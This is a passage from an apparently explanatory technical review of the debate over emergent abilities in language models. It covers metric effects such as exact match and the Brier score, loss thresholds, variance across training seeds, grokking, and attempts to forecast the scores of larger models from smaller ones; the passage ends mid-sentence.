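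Random noise also lowers the emergence score. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, two models that guess independently typically differ by about four points. If most models in a family are guessing and the largest reaches 90 percent, the emergence score is only about 16. Even if the largest model answered every question correctly, the test would need about 3,000 questions for the emergence score to reach 100. A strict cutoff therefore misses many jumps on short tests, so the count of 5 metrics out of 39 is weak evidence that jumps are absent under the other 34.

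The group wrote that the score only suggests emergence, and checked it against labels that Wei assigned by hand. By those labels, emergent abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics. Two of those metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases.

This percentage does not depend on the emergence score, but the paper does not report what share of all BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics. If nine tenths of them did, about nine tenths of the emergent tasks would too, even if the metric had nothing to do with the jumps. The number of metrics without jumps has the same weakness, since several of the 39, such as "gender_minority_bias_score", seem to belong to specialised tasks. A better test would compare how often jumps occur in tasks scored by all-or-nothing metrics and in those scored by graded ones.

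The hand-made labels also have limits. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 BIG-bench tasks and the model in which each ability first appeared. For 25 of them, that model is the largest version of PaLM, so the entire rise appears in a single model, with no larger PaLM to confirm it.

Such cases are especially vulnerable to chance, as the Stanford group also point out. By their count, BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, so some combinations will show apparent jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough to support the argument.

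### LaMDA under the Brier score

The published results for LaMDA included its outputs, so here the group could change the metric directly. They picked tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under the multiple-choice grade. When they scored the same outputs with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

This test is small but important, because the p^L formula does not apply to multiple-choice questions, and Wei and colleagues had used such questions to argue that metrics could not fully explain emergence. However, Berti and colleagues count only three tasks and say that a fourth, on Swahili and English proverbs, showed no jump under the multiple-choice grade either. Wei lists that task as an ability that emerged in the largest LaMDA, so readers of published curves do not always agree on what counts as a jump.

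The Brier score can also improve without any gain in accuracy. A model that puts 0.99 on one of two options at random has an average Brier score of about 0.98, while one that always puts 0.5 on each has a better score of 0.5. Wei and colleagues had found that larger versions of LaMDA gave less extreme probabilities, so part of the smooth improvement may have come from larger models being less overconfident. Separating this effect from gains in accuracy would require knowing how the probabilities were distributed across individual questions. Later experiments, including those in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), cast doubt on whether jumps disappear under the Brier score.

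### Jumps made on purpose

In the remaining tests, the group tried to create jumps where no one had reported any. They chose image models because, according to Stanford HAI, vision researchers do not use metrics as harsh as those common in language research. One experiment used the networks that reconstruct photographs. Two others used image classification, where the usual metric is the share of images a model labels correctly.

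One experiment used LeNet, a small neural network, to recognise handwritten digits. Its accuracy rose with size along an ordinary S-shaped curve. The researchers then gave credit only when a network correctly classified every image in a set of up to ten. A network that is right on 80 percent of single images gets a full set of ten right about 11 percent of the time. This rises to 60 percent for a network with 95 percent accuracy on single images, and to 90 percent for one with 99 percent accuracy. The new curve rose much more abruptly, especially when the researchers plotted only a few network sizes. They got a similar result with transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to classify sequences of up to five handwritten characters.

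The digit experiment is cleaner than the arithmetic one because the images are independent of one another, which justifies the multiplication in the formula. It shows that changing the metric alone can produce a jump in models that improve gradually. It does not show that the metric produced the jumps reported in 2022, which could have other causes. If a graded measure rises smoothly on a task, the sharp rise in the other score needs no further explanation, but this result covers only the task, models and measure tested. A single task on which a suitable graded measure also jumps would show that metrics do not explain every case.

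### Tasks that stay abrupt

Critics of the Stanford paper have proposed several such tasks. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, quoted in Quanta Magazine, praised the paper's treatment of multistep tasks but said that jumps remain in the literature even with one-step predictions or continuous metrics. Berti and colleagues list four examples: an arithmetic task, identifying chemical elements, translating French into English, and transliterating text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, which represents the sounds of speech.

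Three of these come from Wei and colleagues, who plotted them under every metric that BIG-bench provided. Several of those metrics give partial credit. ROUGE and BLEU, for instance, count the words or runs of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Wei later stressed that performance rose sharply at the same scale under every metric.

How much this proves depends on the task. The answer to an arithmetic problem is a single number, which ROUGE and BLEU treat as one word. They give no credit for getting three digits out of four right, so they work much like exact match. Wei and colleagues excluded a word-unscrambling task from the same comparison because word-level partial credit made no sense for it, and it seems the arithmetic task should be excluded for the same reason.

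The chemical elements task is a doubtful example for another reason. Wei and colleagues include it among the emergent tasks in this comparison, but their paper's appendix lists "periodic elements" as improving smoothly. Berti and colleagues report that the creators of BIG-bench found that the leaps on this task and the arithmetic one disappeared under smoother metrics. Whether improvement on these tasks counts as abrupt therefore depends on which graded measure one picks.

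The Stanford group reply that BLEU and ROUGE are themselves sharp metrics. In their simulations, a ROUGE score fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 percent. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that match, and a run of four matches only if all four words are right. BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because it contains no run of four.

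For longer answers, though, BLEU penalizes errors much less than exact match does. If each word is right with probability p, independently of the others, the four shares are roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is p to the power of 2.5. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 then raises BLEU from about 0.41 to 0.77, while exact match on 20 words rises from 0.0008 to 0.12. BLEU can exaggerate a gradual improvement, but on long texts it is unlikely to make one look like a leap from almost nothing. This weakens but does not refute the French translation example, which also used BLEU and which Berti and colleagues trace to the researcher Jacob Steinhardt.

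IPA transliteration is the hardest case for the Stanford explanation, because the jump also appears in the loss. Wei concedes that the loss on the arithmetic task is slightly smoother than the score, but points to a large kink in the transliteration loss that breaks the earlier trend. The Stanford explanation depends on the loss falling smoothly, so the metric cannot have created the kink.

The Stanford group later allowed for such cases. The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The published version calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and adds that others may genuinely appear abruptly. Both versions say that language models could still display emergent abilities. The published version discusses possible causes, including a scaling law that changes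 slope at some size, and a theory that models learn many separate small skills and can solve a task once they have all the skills the task requires.

The kink may also be due to extra training data. According to Wei and colleagues, the five LaMDA models from 1.1 to 29 billion parameters were each trained on between 132 and 142 billion tokens. The next model, with 69 billion parameters, was trained on 292 billion, and the largest on 674 billion. The scores began to rise, and the loss to bend, at about the point where the developers started adding data as well as parameters. The extra data may have helped with transliteration in a way that extra parameters alone had not. Testing this would require a family of models of different sizes, all trained on the same amount of text.

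## Whether jumps survive graded measures in training experiments

Researchers who train their own models can hold the training text fixed, save copies of a model as it learns, and repeat a run with different random choices. Those who have done so since 2024 report abrupt changes that still appear under graded measures, but the experiments differ in what changes abruptly.

### Scores plotted against loss

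*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by a team from the Chinese AI company Zhipu and Tsinghua University, plots performance against pre-training loss instead of model size. Pre-training loss is the model's average loss on the general text it trains on. The team argues that it is a better measure than size of how much a model has learned. For example, LLaMA-13B can outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, although its training took less computation, because it learned from more text that was also better filtered.

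The team trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a saved copy, or checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens. It also trained 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same token vocabulary, basic design and mixture of English and Chinese text.

On eight of the team's twelve tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of math word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, the three large models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a probability of about 11 percent for the correct next token. Models of different sizes had about the same scores at the same loss.

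The team proposes a new definition on this basis. An ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower pre-training loss have it. In symbols,

$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f(L) grows as the loss falls. If the amount of training text is fixed, the loss depends on the number of parameters N as

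$$L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$$

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are positive constants. The loss reaches the threshold when N equals N₀(η − L∞) raised to the power −1/α, with the power applying only to the bracket. A threshold in loss therefore looks like a threshold in size to anyone who compares models trained on the same amount of text, as Wei and colleagues often did. Developers can forecast the loss of a larger model, but this does not tell them η, which the team found by training models that crossed it.

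The curve for these four tests has a bend but no step. The change is only mildly sudden, since a model just past the threshold does barely better than guessing. It matters more for forecasting, because nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part of the curve.

Only the three large runs show the bend, because none of the 28 models trained on less text rose clearly above chance on the four tests. The team checked the general link between loss and scores on two outside families of models, LLaMA and Pythia, but could not check the threshold on either. The largest Pythia model does not beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers did not publish the necessary curves. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the vocabulary and the training text, so it does not apply to other models.

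Too few questions cannot explain the flat stretch on MMLU. The team used 14,042, so a guesser would typically score within half a point of 25 percent, and even a weak ability should have shown. The multiple-choice format cannot be the whole reason either, because scores rose from the start on RACE, a reading test with the same kind of questions and a similar prompt. The team suspects that MMLU is harder because it requires a broad range of knowledge, while RACE supplies a passage to answer from.

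### What a falling Brier score means

To test the Stanford explanation, the team also scored MMLU and C-Eval with two graded measures. The probability that the model gave to the correct option began to rise only when the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score was already improving before the loss reached the threshold, and it continued to improve after that.

Expanding the squares in the Brier score for one question shows what can drive that early improvement:

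$$\text{Brier score} = 1 + \sum_j p_j^2 - 2\,p_{\text{correct}}$$

Here p_j is the probability the model gives option j. Only the last term depends on which option is correct. The sum of squares depends on how confident the model is, regardless of whether it is right. With four options, a model scores 0 if it puts all its probability on the correct one, 2 if it puts it all on a wrong one, and 0.75 if it gives each option a quarter.

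The table applies this to models whose answers don't depend on the question. Each model always gives one particular letter the highest probability and splits the rest evenly among the other three. On the test, each letter is correct equally often.

| Probability on the favourite letter | Accuracy | Average probability of the correct option | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
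| 0.70 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| 0.40 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 (no favourite) | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A model that moves down this table halves its Brier score without learning anything about any question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* gives the first and last rows as its example, and argues that only a fall below 0.75 counts as progress on the task. The formula supports this reading of the paper's results. While the score was above 0.75, the average probability of the correct option was not rising, so the early fall in the score must have come from less extreme probabilities.

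Because LaMDA's Brier score fell smoothly with size, the Stanford group concluded that the jump in accuracy came from the metric. The Zhipu team compares the same scores with that of a uniform guess and finds that only the largest LaMDA beats it, which the team takes as support for emergence. This comparison is valid only if the team has correctly guessed how the Stanford group calculated the scores. It suspects that the Stanford group divided each score by the number of options, because the smallest model's 0.25 on the Swahili proverbs task would otherwise be too good. With that division, a uniform guess scores 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five.

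The Zhipu team has the better argument on the general point, although reducing overconfidence does matter to anyone who relies on a model's stated probabilities. The average probability of the correct option is as graded as the Brier score but does not reward a model for becoming less overconfident, so the bend it shows on MMLU is hard to attribute to the metric.

The two sets of word problems, however, require several correct steps, and the team scored them only by exact match. The Stanford explanation could therefore still hold for both sets, which are half of the tests that showed a threshold.

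### The same recipe with different seeds

A training run starts from random weights and sees its examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so the same training setup produces different models with different seeds. Because large runs are expensive, researchers usually train only one model of each size, and each point on a scaling curve is then a single sample from the models that the setup could have produced.

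In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers hundreds of times to see the whole range of outcomes. In one task, the model received two numbers and had to count from the first to the second. The training examples were up to 30 numbers long, and the test examples were 60 long. In the other task, the model added numbers, with training examples up to length 35 and test examples of length 40. To make addition learnable, they had the models write the answer backwards and added hints marking each digit's position. They used 250 seeds for every model size in the counting task and 200 in the addition task.

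At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that failed on the longer examples and one that mostly succeeded. Zhao and colleagues then drew scaling curves in the usual way, with one run per size, and rated each curve with the emergence score from BIG-bench and a companion score for straightness. Some seeds gave abrupt curves and others nearly straight ones, although the data and settings were identical.

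A gradual change in the odds of success can produce a jump. Suppose, for example, that a failed run always scores 5 percent and a successful one 95 percent, and that success becomes more likely as models grow.

| Model | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| Third | 40% | 41% | 5% |
| Fourth | 60% | 59% | 95% |
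| Largest | 80% | 77% | 95% |

The average score rises steadily with model size, while the most common score jumps from 5 to 95 percent between the third and fourth sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a slightly less than even chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could occur in any of four places. About equally often, at least one larger model will do worse than a smaller one.

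The addition results are similar. The most common accuracy rose sharply at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20 percent accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. But when the researchers increased the number of layers from two to three, a group of highly successful runs suddenly appeared. When they widened the models instead, the change came at two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads carry information between positions in the text.) Zhao and colleagues interpret these points as the minimum capacity the task requires. Single-layer models failed at the longer counting sequences at every width, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths in their training data.

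These tasks do seem to have an abrupt threshold, but it is well below the model size at which a typical run succeeds. Someone who had trained one model of each size would probably have overestimated the threshold.

The counting task also shows that a curve that falls before it rises can mislead, even though relabelling the score axis cannot remove the fall. As the researchers widened the models, average accuracy first fell and then recovered. Only the share of successful runs, which they defined here as those above 50 percent, had dipped, while the average among those runs improved throughout.

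### Clusters under graded loss

Exact match could have created the two groups by itself, so the researchers tried a graded measure. They took the loss on the token in each answer that the model gave the lowest probability, averaged this over all the answers, and found that the runs still formed clusters.

Worst-token loss is graded, but it resembles exact match more than average loss does. Suppose a model gives 39 of the correct tokens in a 40-token answer a probability of 0.99 and the other a probability of 0.10. The average loss per token is about 0.07, and the worst-token loss is 2.30. If all 40 tokens had a probability of 0.99, both would be 0.01. The researchers chose the worst token because errors are rare in long answers and an average hides them. That choice is reasonable if one wrong digit ruins a sum, but it assumes the view of the task that the Stanford group questioned. The measure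 is also continuous but nonlinear, and the Stanford group blamed nonlinear metrics as well as discontinuous ones.

The MMLU experiment avoids this objection because it uses the ordinary loss. Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues started from two already trained models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 runs with different random weights for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

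When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10 percent, they split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, all of them scored around chance or better. All versions of the larger model already did so at 10 percent.

The loss on MMLU also split into groups at the 10 percent mixture. To check that this was not noise, the researchers used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. The result, p < 0.001, means that a single-peaked distribution would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand experiments. In the models trained on 5 percent MMLU, groups appeared in the loss that were not visible in accuracy. Loss on the training data as a whole had a single smooth peak across the same kind of runs, so the split was specific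 to MMLU.

These models differed in whether they could answer in the required form. Guessing gives 25 percent, so a model near zero must be failing to produce valid answers. The bend in the Zhipu team's MMLU curve comes at higher scores, where models go from guessing to knowing some of the answers. Both studies found a threshold on the same benchmark, but they were measuring different abilities.

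In the third experiment, researchers trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. English speakers do this by moving the main auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule, moving whichever auxiliary comes first, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The researchers trained the models only on questions that fit both rules and tested them on questions that fit only the English one. They also varied how many of the other training sentences had a structure that favours the English rule, and trained 80 models with different random seeds for each setting.

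When 90 percent of the sentences were of this kind, three-layer models formed a single group with an accuracy of about 70 percent. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored zero. Here too, the loss split into groups and the dip test was significant. A six-layer model that scores zero has learned the wrong rule and applies it consistently, so "absent" would describe its ability poorly.

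This task also shows that the odds do not always change gradually. When the share of helpful sentences reached 10 percent, the average across all seeds jumped from near zero to about 80 percent.

### What random outcomes mean for the two camps

These results are a problem for the Stanford explanation because its formula gives every model of a given size the same chance p of getting a token right. If some runs succeed and others fail, the average describes none of them, and it can be smooth even if each curve that researchers actually see has a jump. A graded metric also cannot remove the difference between two groups of models that have learned different things.

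These results also undermine the idea that an ability emerges at a particular scale. The thresholds that Wei and colleagues listed came from published curves, which usually show one model per size. If GPT-3's arithmetic depended on chance as much as addition did in these small transformers, a second training run might have put the threshold at a different scale. A forecast would then have to include both the probability that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. A developer who trains only one model at the largest size cannot estimate that probability from its result.

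It is uncertain whether large language models vary this much. The small transformers had to handle sequences longer than any in training, or to choose between rules that the training questions did not distinguish. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that found little harmful variation when the test resembles the training data. In the MMLU experiment, the models had to relearn after losing a layer, which may not work like learning for the first time. The Zhipu team's three large runs also show no sign of such variation, since all three rose above chance at about the same loss. But three runs are too few to rule it out, particularly if failures are rare.

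### Grokking and progress inside the network

A third kind of experiment follows one model through training and looks for changes that its answers do not show. The standard example is grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022 in *Grokking: Generalization beyond overfitting on small algorithmic datasets*. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 plus 7 is 3. The networks were trained on part of the table of answers and tested on the rest. They soon answered every training example correctly but did no better than chance on the unseen examples. Much later, their accuracy on the unseen examples rose abruptly to near-perfect. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* says that this delay can last hundreds of thousands of training steps.

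The loss on the unseen examples also drops steeply, so a graded measure of the outputs does not show steady progress either. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found gradual change by looking inside the network. They worked out how a small transformer that had grokked modular addition did the task, which was by representing numbers as positions on circles and adding them by rotation. They then went back to earlier checkpoints and measured how well the network did when they kept only the part of its output that came from this method. This measure began to improve before the ordinary test loss did. In their account, the general method grew gradually alongside the memorised answers, and the visible jump came late, as training removed what the network had memorised.

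The researchers needed the finished network to design the measure, which limits its use as a warning. The blog post on parity has the same problem. An internal measure built this way can show that an abrupt change had gradual causes, but researchers can use it to predict abrupt changes in later models only if those models learn the task by the same method.

The Zhipu team suggests that something like grokking might explain its threshold. A language model may already have fitted particular patterns in its training text, such as addition, even though it has not memorised the text as a whole. The team did not look inside its models to test this.

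### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss

Nanda and colleagues found gradual progress behind a jump, whereas Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for jumps behind gradual progress. They start from the premise that many S-shaped curves with different timing add up to a smooth one, so a smoothly falling loss could be the sum of many separate breakthroughs, just as a benchmark score can rise steadily while each question flips from wrong to right.

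Looking at each token's loss separately is not enough to find them, because predicting a single token may require several skills that the model learns at different times. The researchers therefore also split the loss by direction of movement. A network's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point, which moves a little at every training step. For an example x and a direction b, the change in loss that belongs to that direction is approximately

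$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \; \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is the slope of the loss on x in direction b, and the second is how far the weights moved in that direction between two measurements. The method, called POLCA, also corrects for curvature and uses the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply at successive checkpoints. Adding up the changes gives one curve for each token and direction, and a clustering program groups tokens with similarly shaped curves.

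The researchers tested this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. The model had to learn both to add each pair of digits and to carry. The table compares several ways of splitting the loss. A group's break counts as late if it comes, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss has levelled off.

| What the researchers grouped | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late break |
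|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by direction (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

About half of the digit additions in random sums produce a carry, so a group with 51 percent carries is no evidence that a method has isolated carrying. The ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but carrying became visible only when the researchers split the loss further. The comparison somewhat favors POLCA, because the table gives the purest group each method found, and POLCA has more chances to find a pure one by clustering the tokens again for every direction. Even so, one of its two leading directions already yielded a group with 90 percent carries.

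Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the exercise with a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Some groups matched recognisable constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. They could label at least one group with one or two parts of speech in 22 of the 26 directions they kept, and they refined these labels by hand.

If this is right, a smooth loss curve is only weak evidence that a model learns gradually, yet the Stanford argument uses it as evidence of that. But a steady fall can always be written as the sum of a sharp fall and another curve that makes up the difference, so finding abrupt parts in a smooth total does not by itself show that the model learned in bursts. The results also depend heavily on the choice of directions. The researchers removed every direction along which the average loss rose, and for each remaining direction they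 dropped the tokens whose loss rose, nearly half of them in the arithmetic experiment. They acknowledge that the best set of directions is an open question and that they tested only small models.

Their strongest support is that one group of curves contains almost only cases of carrying, even though the clustering program had no information about carries. That is unlikely to be an accident of the method. But the check worked because the researchers already knew that carrying is a separate skill. For a skill that nobody has thought of, there would be no labels to compare the groups with.

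### A case where the measure explains the break

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* illustrates how a measure can look continuous and still contain an all-or-nothing rule. The researchers used five seeds to train a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. Between epochs 230 and 250, several statistics of its output changed together, while the loss did not change unusually. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed.

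All these statistics depend on classifying words as correct or incorrect, and a word is correct only if the whole word appears in the training text, so "yo" is incorrect even though it is one letter short of "you". If the model's chance of getting each character right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its chance of getting a one-letter word right rises by the same amount, but its chance of getting a three-letter word right rises from 0.13 to 0.73. The chance of getting a longer word right rises later and more steeply, so the average length of correct words would rise even if the model improved steadily.

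The paper's main measure has a similar weakness. The authors cut the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each window, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. They did the same for the incorrect words. During training, the ratio for correct words fell from about 1 to well below 1, while the ratio for incorrect words rose towards 1. The authors interpret this as the model reorganising how it produces words.

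Simple probability predicts the same exchange. If a share q of the words is correct, and each word is right or wrong independently of its neighbours, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.2, while the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The measures agree partly because they all follow the share of correct words, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the authors suggest. The brief peaks around epoch 240 still need an explanation.

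### Which internal measure to trust

Looking inside a model does not end the argument about metrics, because researchers still have to choose what to measure there.

The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. In his view, an ability is emergent if it belongs to the network as a whole and arises from the interaction of simple parts, none of which has it. For example, a network's ability to recognise cats is spread across its weights rather than located in any one neuron. That may be a good account of emergence, but it would apply equally to an ability that develops slowly, so it cannot settle whether an ability arrived suddenly or whether anyone could have predicted it.

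For those questions, the best evidence for an internal measure is that changing the mechanism it tracks also changes the behaviour. A measure that only moves together with a score could be following something else, such as the share of correct words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions a suitable kind of experiment on induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue patterns it has already seen in a text. Researchers altered the design of the network and found that this could determine when the mechanism formed, and whether it formed at all. If the related ability appears earlier or later along with the mechanism, there is good reason to think the measure tracks the mechanism behind the ability.

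To forecast an ability, researchers would also have to fix the measure before the ability appears, and then show that it predicts correctly in new runs, with other seeds and at larger sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* outlines how developers could use such measures. They would set an acceptable range for a chosen quantity in advance, monitor it at every checkpoint, and intervene in training if it left that range. According to the survey, researchers have demonstrated individual steps of this procedure, but no published system carries out all of it at scale.

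## Attempts to forecast task scores from smaller models

A graded measure that improves smoothly in small models would be most useful if developers could use it to predict a larger model's exact match score. Researchers call such a measure a surrogate metric. In his 2023 blog post, Wei wrote that a surrogate metric would be very significant, but that he had not seen "any substantial evidence" that one could predict exact match or multiple-choice scores. He also outlined a test in which researchers would measure the loss and accuracy of several small models, predict the loss of a large model, and convert that loss into a predicted accuracy. If this worked for an ability that the small models seem to lack, the ability's appearance in larger models would be predictable, even if accuracy rose steeply.

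A correct forecast is stronger evidence if it was recorded before the large model was finished, when it could still turn out to be wrong. Most published attempts are backtests, in which researchers who already have the large model's score fit a formula to the smaller models only and check how close it comes. They can easily end up with the formula that happens to work. A curve fitted to all the models is not a forecast, because the largest model's score was used to fit it.

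### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts OpenAI made while GPT-4 was still in training. One, made shortly after training began, predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code. It was based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute (the amount of computation used in training), and it was very accurate.

The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which a model's program either passes or fails. OpenAI recorded it before training ended, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

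$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

where C is compute, α and k are positive constants, and the left side is an average over a set P of problems. This is close to the Stanford formula, in which the negative logarithm of the exact match score also falls as a power of scale. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

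This is good evidence that a pass-or-fail score can be predictable over a large range of compute. But OpenAI could include a problem only if the smaller models solved it at least once in many attempts. The 15 problems it left out are the most likely to require something the smaller models could not do at all.

The average logarithm of the pass rate also does not determine the average pass rate. A model that solves one problem in 90 percent of its attempts and another in 0.1 percent has an average pass rate of about 45 percent, but its average logarithm is the same as that of a model that solves both problems 3 percent of the time. Grouping the problems by difficulty reduces this ambiguity, because pass rates within a group are more alike.

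OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation failed. Its earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The company said it planned to register forecasts for more abilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal. It did not publish GPT-4's size, compute or training data, so outsiders could not repeat its forecasts.

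### Counting rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, made an open attempt at the same kind of forecast. They reasoned that small models score zero on many tasks only because ordinary tests have too little resolution. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question again and again until r of its answers are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is

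$$\text{PU} = r/K$$

They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped at about 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates of around one in 100,000.

They prove that this is a maximum likelihood estimate, but it tends to be too high when r is this small. If a model's true success rate is 0.001, the estimate averages about 0.007 with r = 1 and about 0.002 with r = 2. The forecasts and the results they are compared with share this bias, so the comparison is still informative, but the estimates are not accurate success rates.

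Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the models with up to 1.5 billion to predict the performance of the largest. They tried fitting one curve to the average over all questions and a separate curve to each question. For questions that the small models never solved, Hu and colleagues predicted the largest model's loss on the correct answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relation between the two on easier questions. Wei had outlined essentially the same procedure.

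| Task and model series | Measured success rate of the largest model | Error with one curve for all questions | Error with one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 9% too high | 0.05% too low |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 21% too high | 3% too high |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | 9% too high | 2% too high |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.26% | 9% too low | 19% too high |

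The errors are percentages of the measured rate. The paper's abstract mentions only the smallest error and describes that forecast as made before training started, but the paper itself presents both versions of the forecast alongside the result, as in a backtest.

The forecast also covered a short range. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, because the training text grew in proportion, took about 2.6 times as much compute to train. The GPT-4 forecast covered a factor of 1,000 in compute.

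Emoji Movie, a task in which the model names the film represented by a row of emoji, is a well-known example of emergence. The forecast shows that models can improve fairly steadily while still scoring zero on an ordinary test. But a model that succeeds about once in 400 attempts is still on the flat part of the ordinary score curve, so the experiment did not test whether the formula could predict the steep part.

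The formula did not hold when Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight BIG-bench tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from a few examples. Under the formula, the logarithm of −log(PU) should fall in a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases, but in five of the tasks it fell faster and faster. A forecast based on the smaller models would therefore underestimate the scores of larger ones. Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence" and say that they could fit it but not yet predict it. The other three tasks lacked measurements for the smallest models, which had not succeeded once in 100,000 attempts.

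They also prove that multi-step reasoning cannot explain the acceleration if each step follows the formula. As models grow, the step that improves most slowly causes a growing share of the failures, so the success rate on the whole task rises more slowly than the formula predicts. The Stanford explanation, which multiplies the chances of getting each token right, can account for a late rise but not for this acceleration. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for a task and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. A formula with two such mechanisms fits the curves better, but it has four adjustable constants instead of two, so the better fit is weak evidence for this explanation.

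*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) backtested a similar formula over a longer range. It used Pythia, a family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, whose checkpoints span about five orders of magnitude in compute. The models attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The score was pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

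On GSM8K, with one or 100 attempts, the formula was reliable only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the largest model's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models within a factor of about 30. Even then, the error for one or 100 attempts was about 10 percent of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 2 percent, an error of that size would put the forecast at about 1.4 or 3 percent.

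They also tried the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution as a surrogate metric. Its relation to the pass rate was much more stable, and barely changed when they fitted it on models with only about 1/100,000 of the largest model's compute. But the resulting predictions were no more accurate overall. The formula also needs the larger model's probability as an input, so a real forecast would require predicting that probability first.

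The Zhipu team had reported that even the largest Pythia model did no better than chance on GSM8K, so these results again concern progress too small for an ordinary test to detect. Some of that progress may come from better guessing, because the answers are numbers and a model can hit on the right one in 10,000 attempts without solving the problem. Hu and colleagues had removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it", because a model could also produce those by chance.

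### How wrong options make multiple-choice scores unpredictable

PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice tests, because guessing gives the right answer so often that it hides a weak ability. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identified a further problem by following the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

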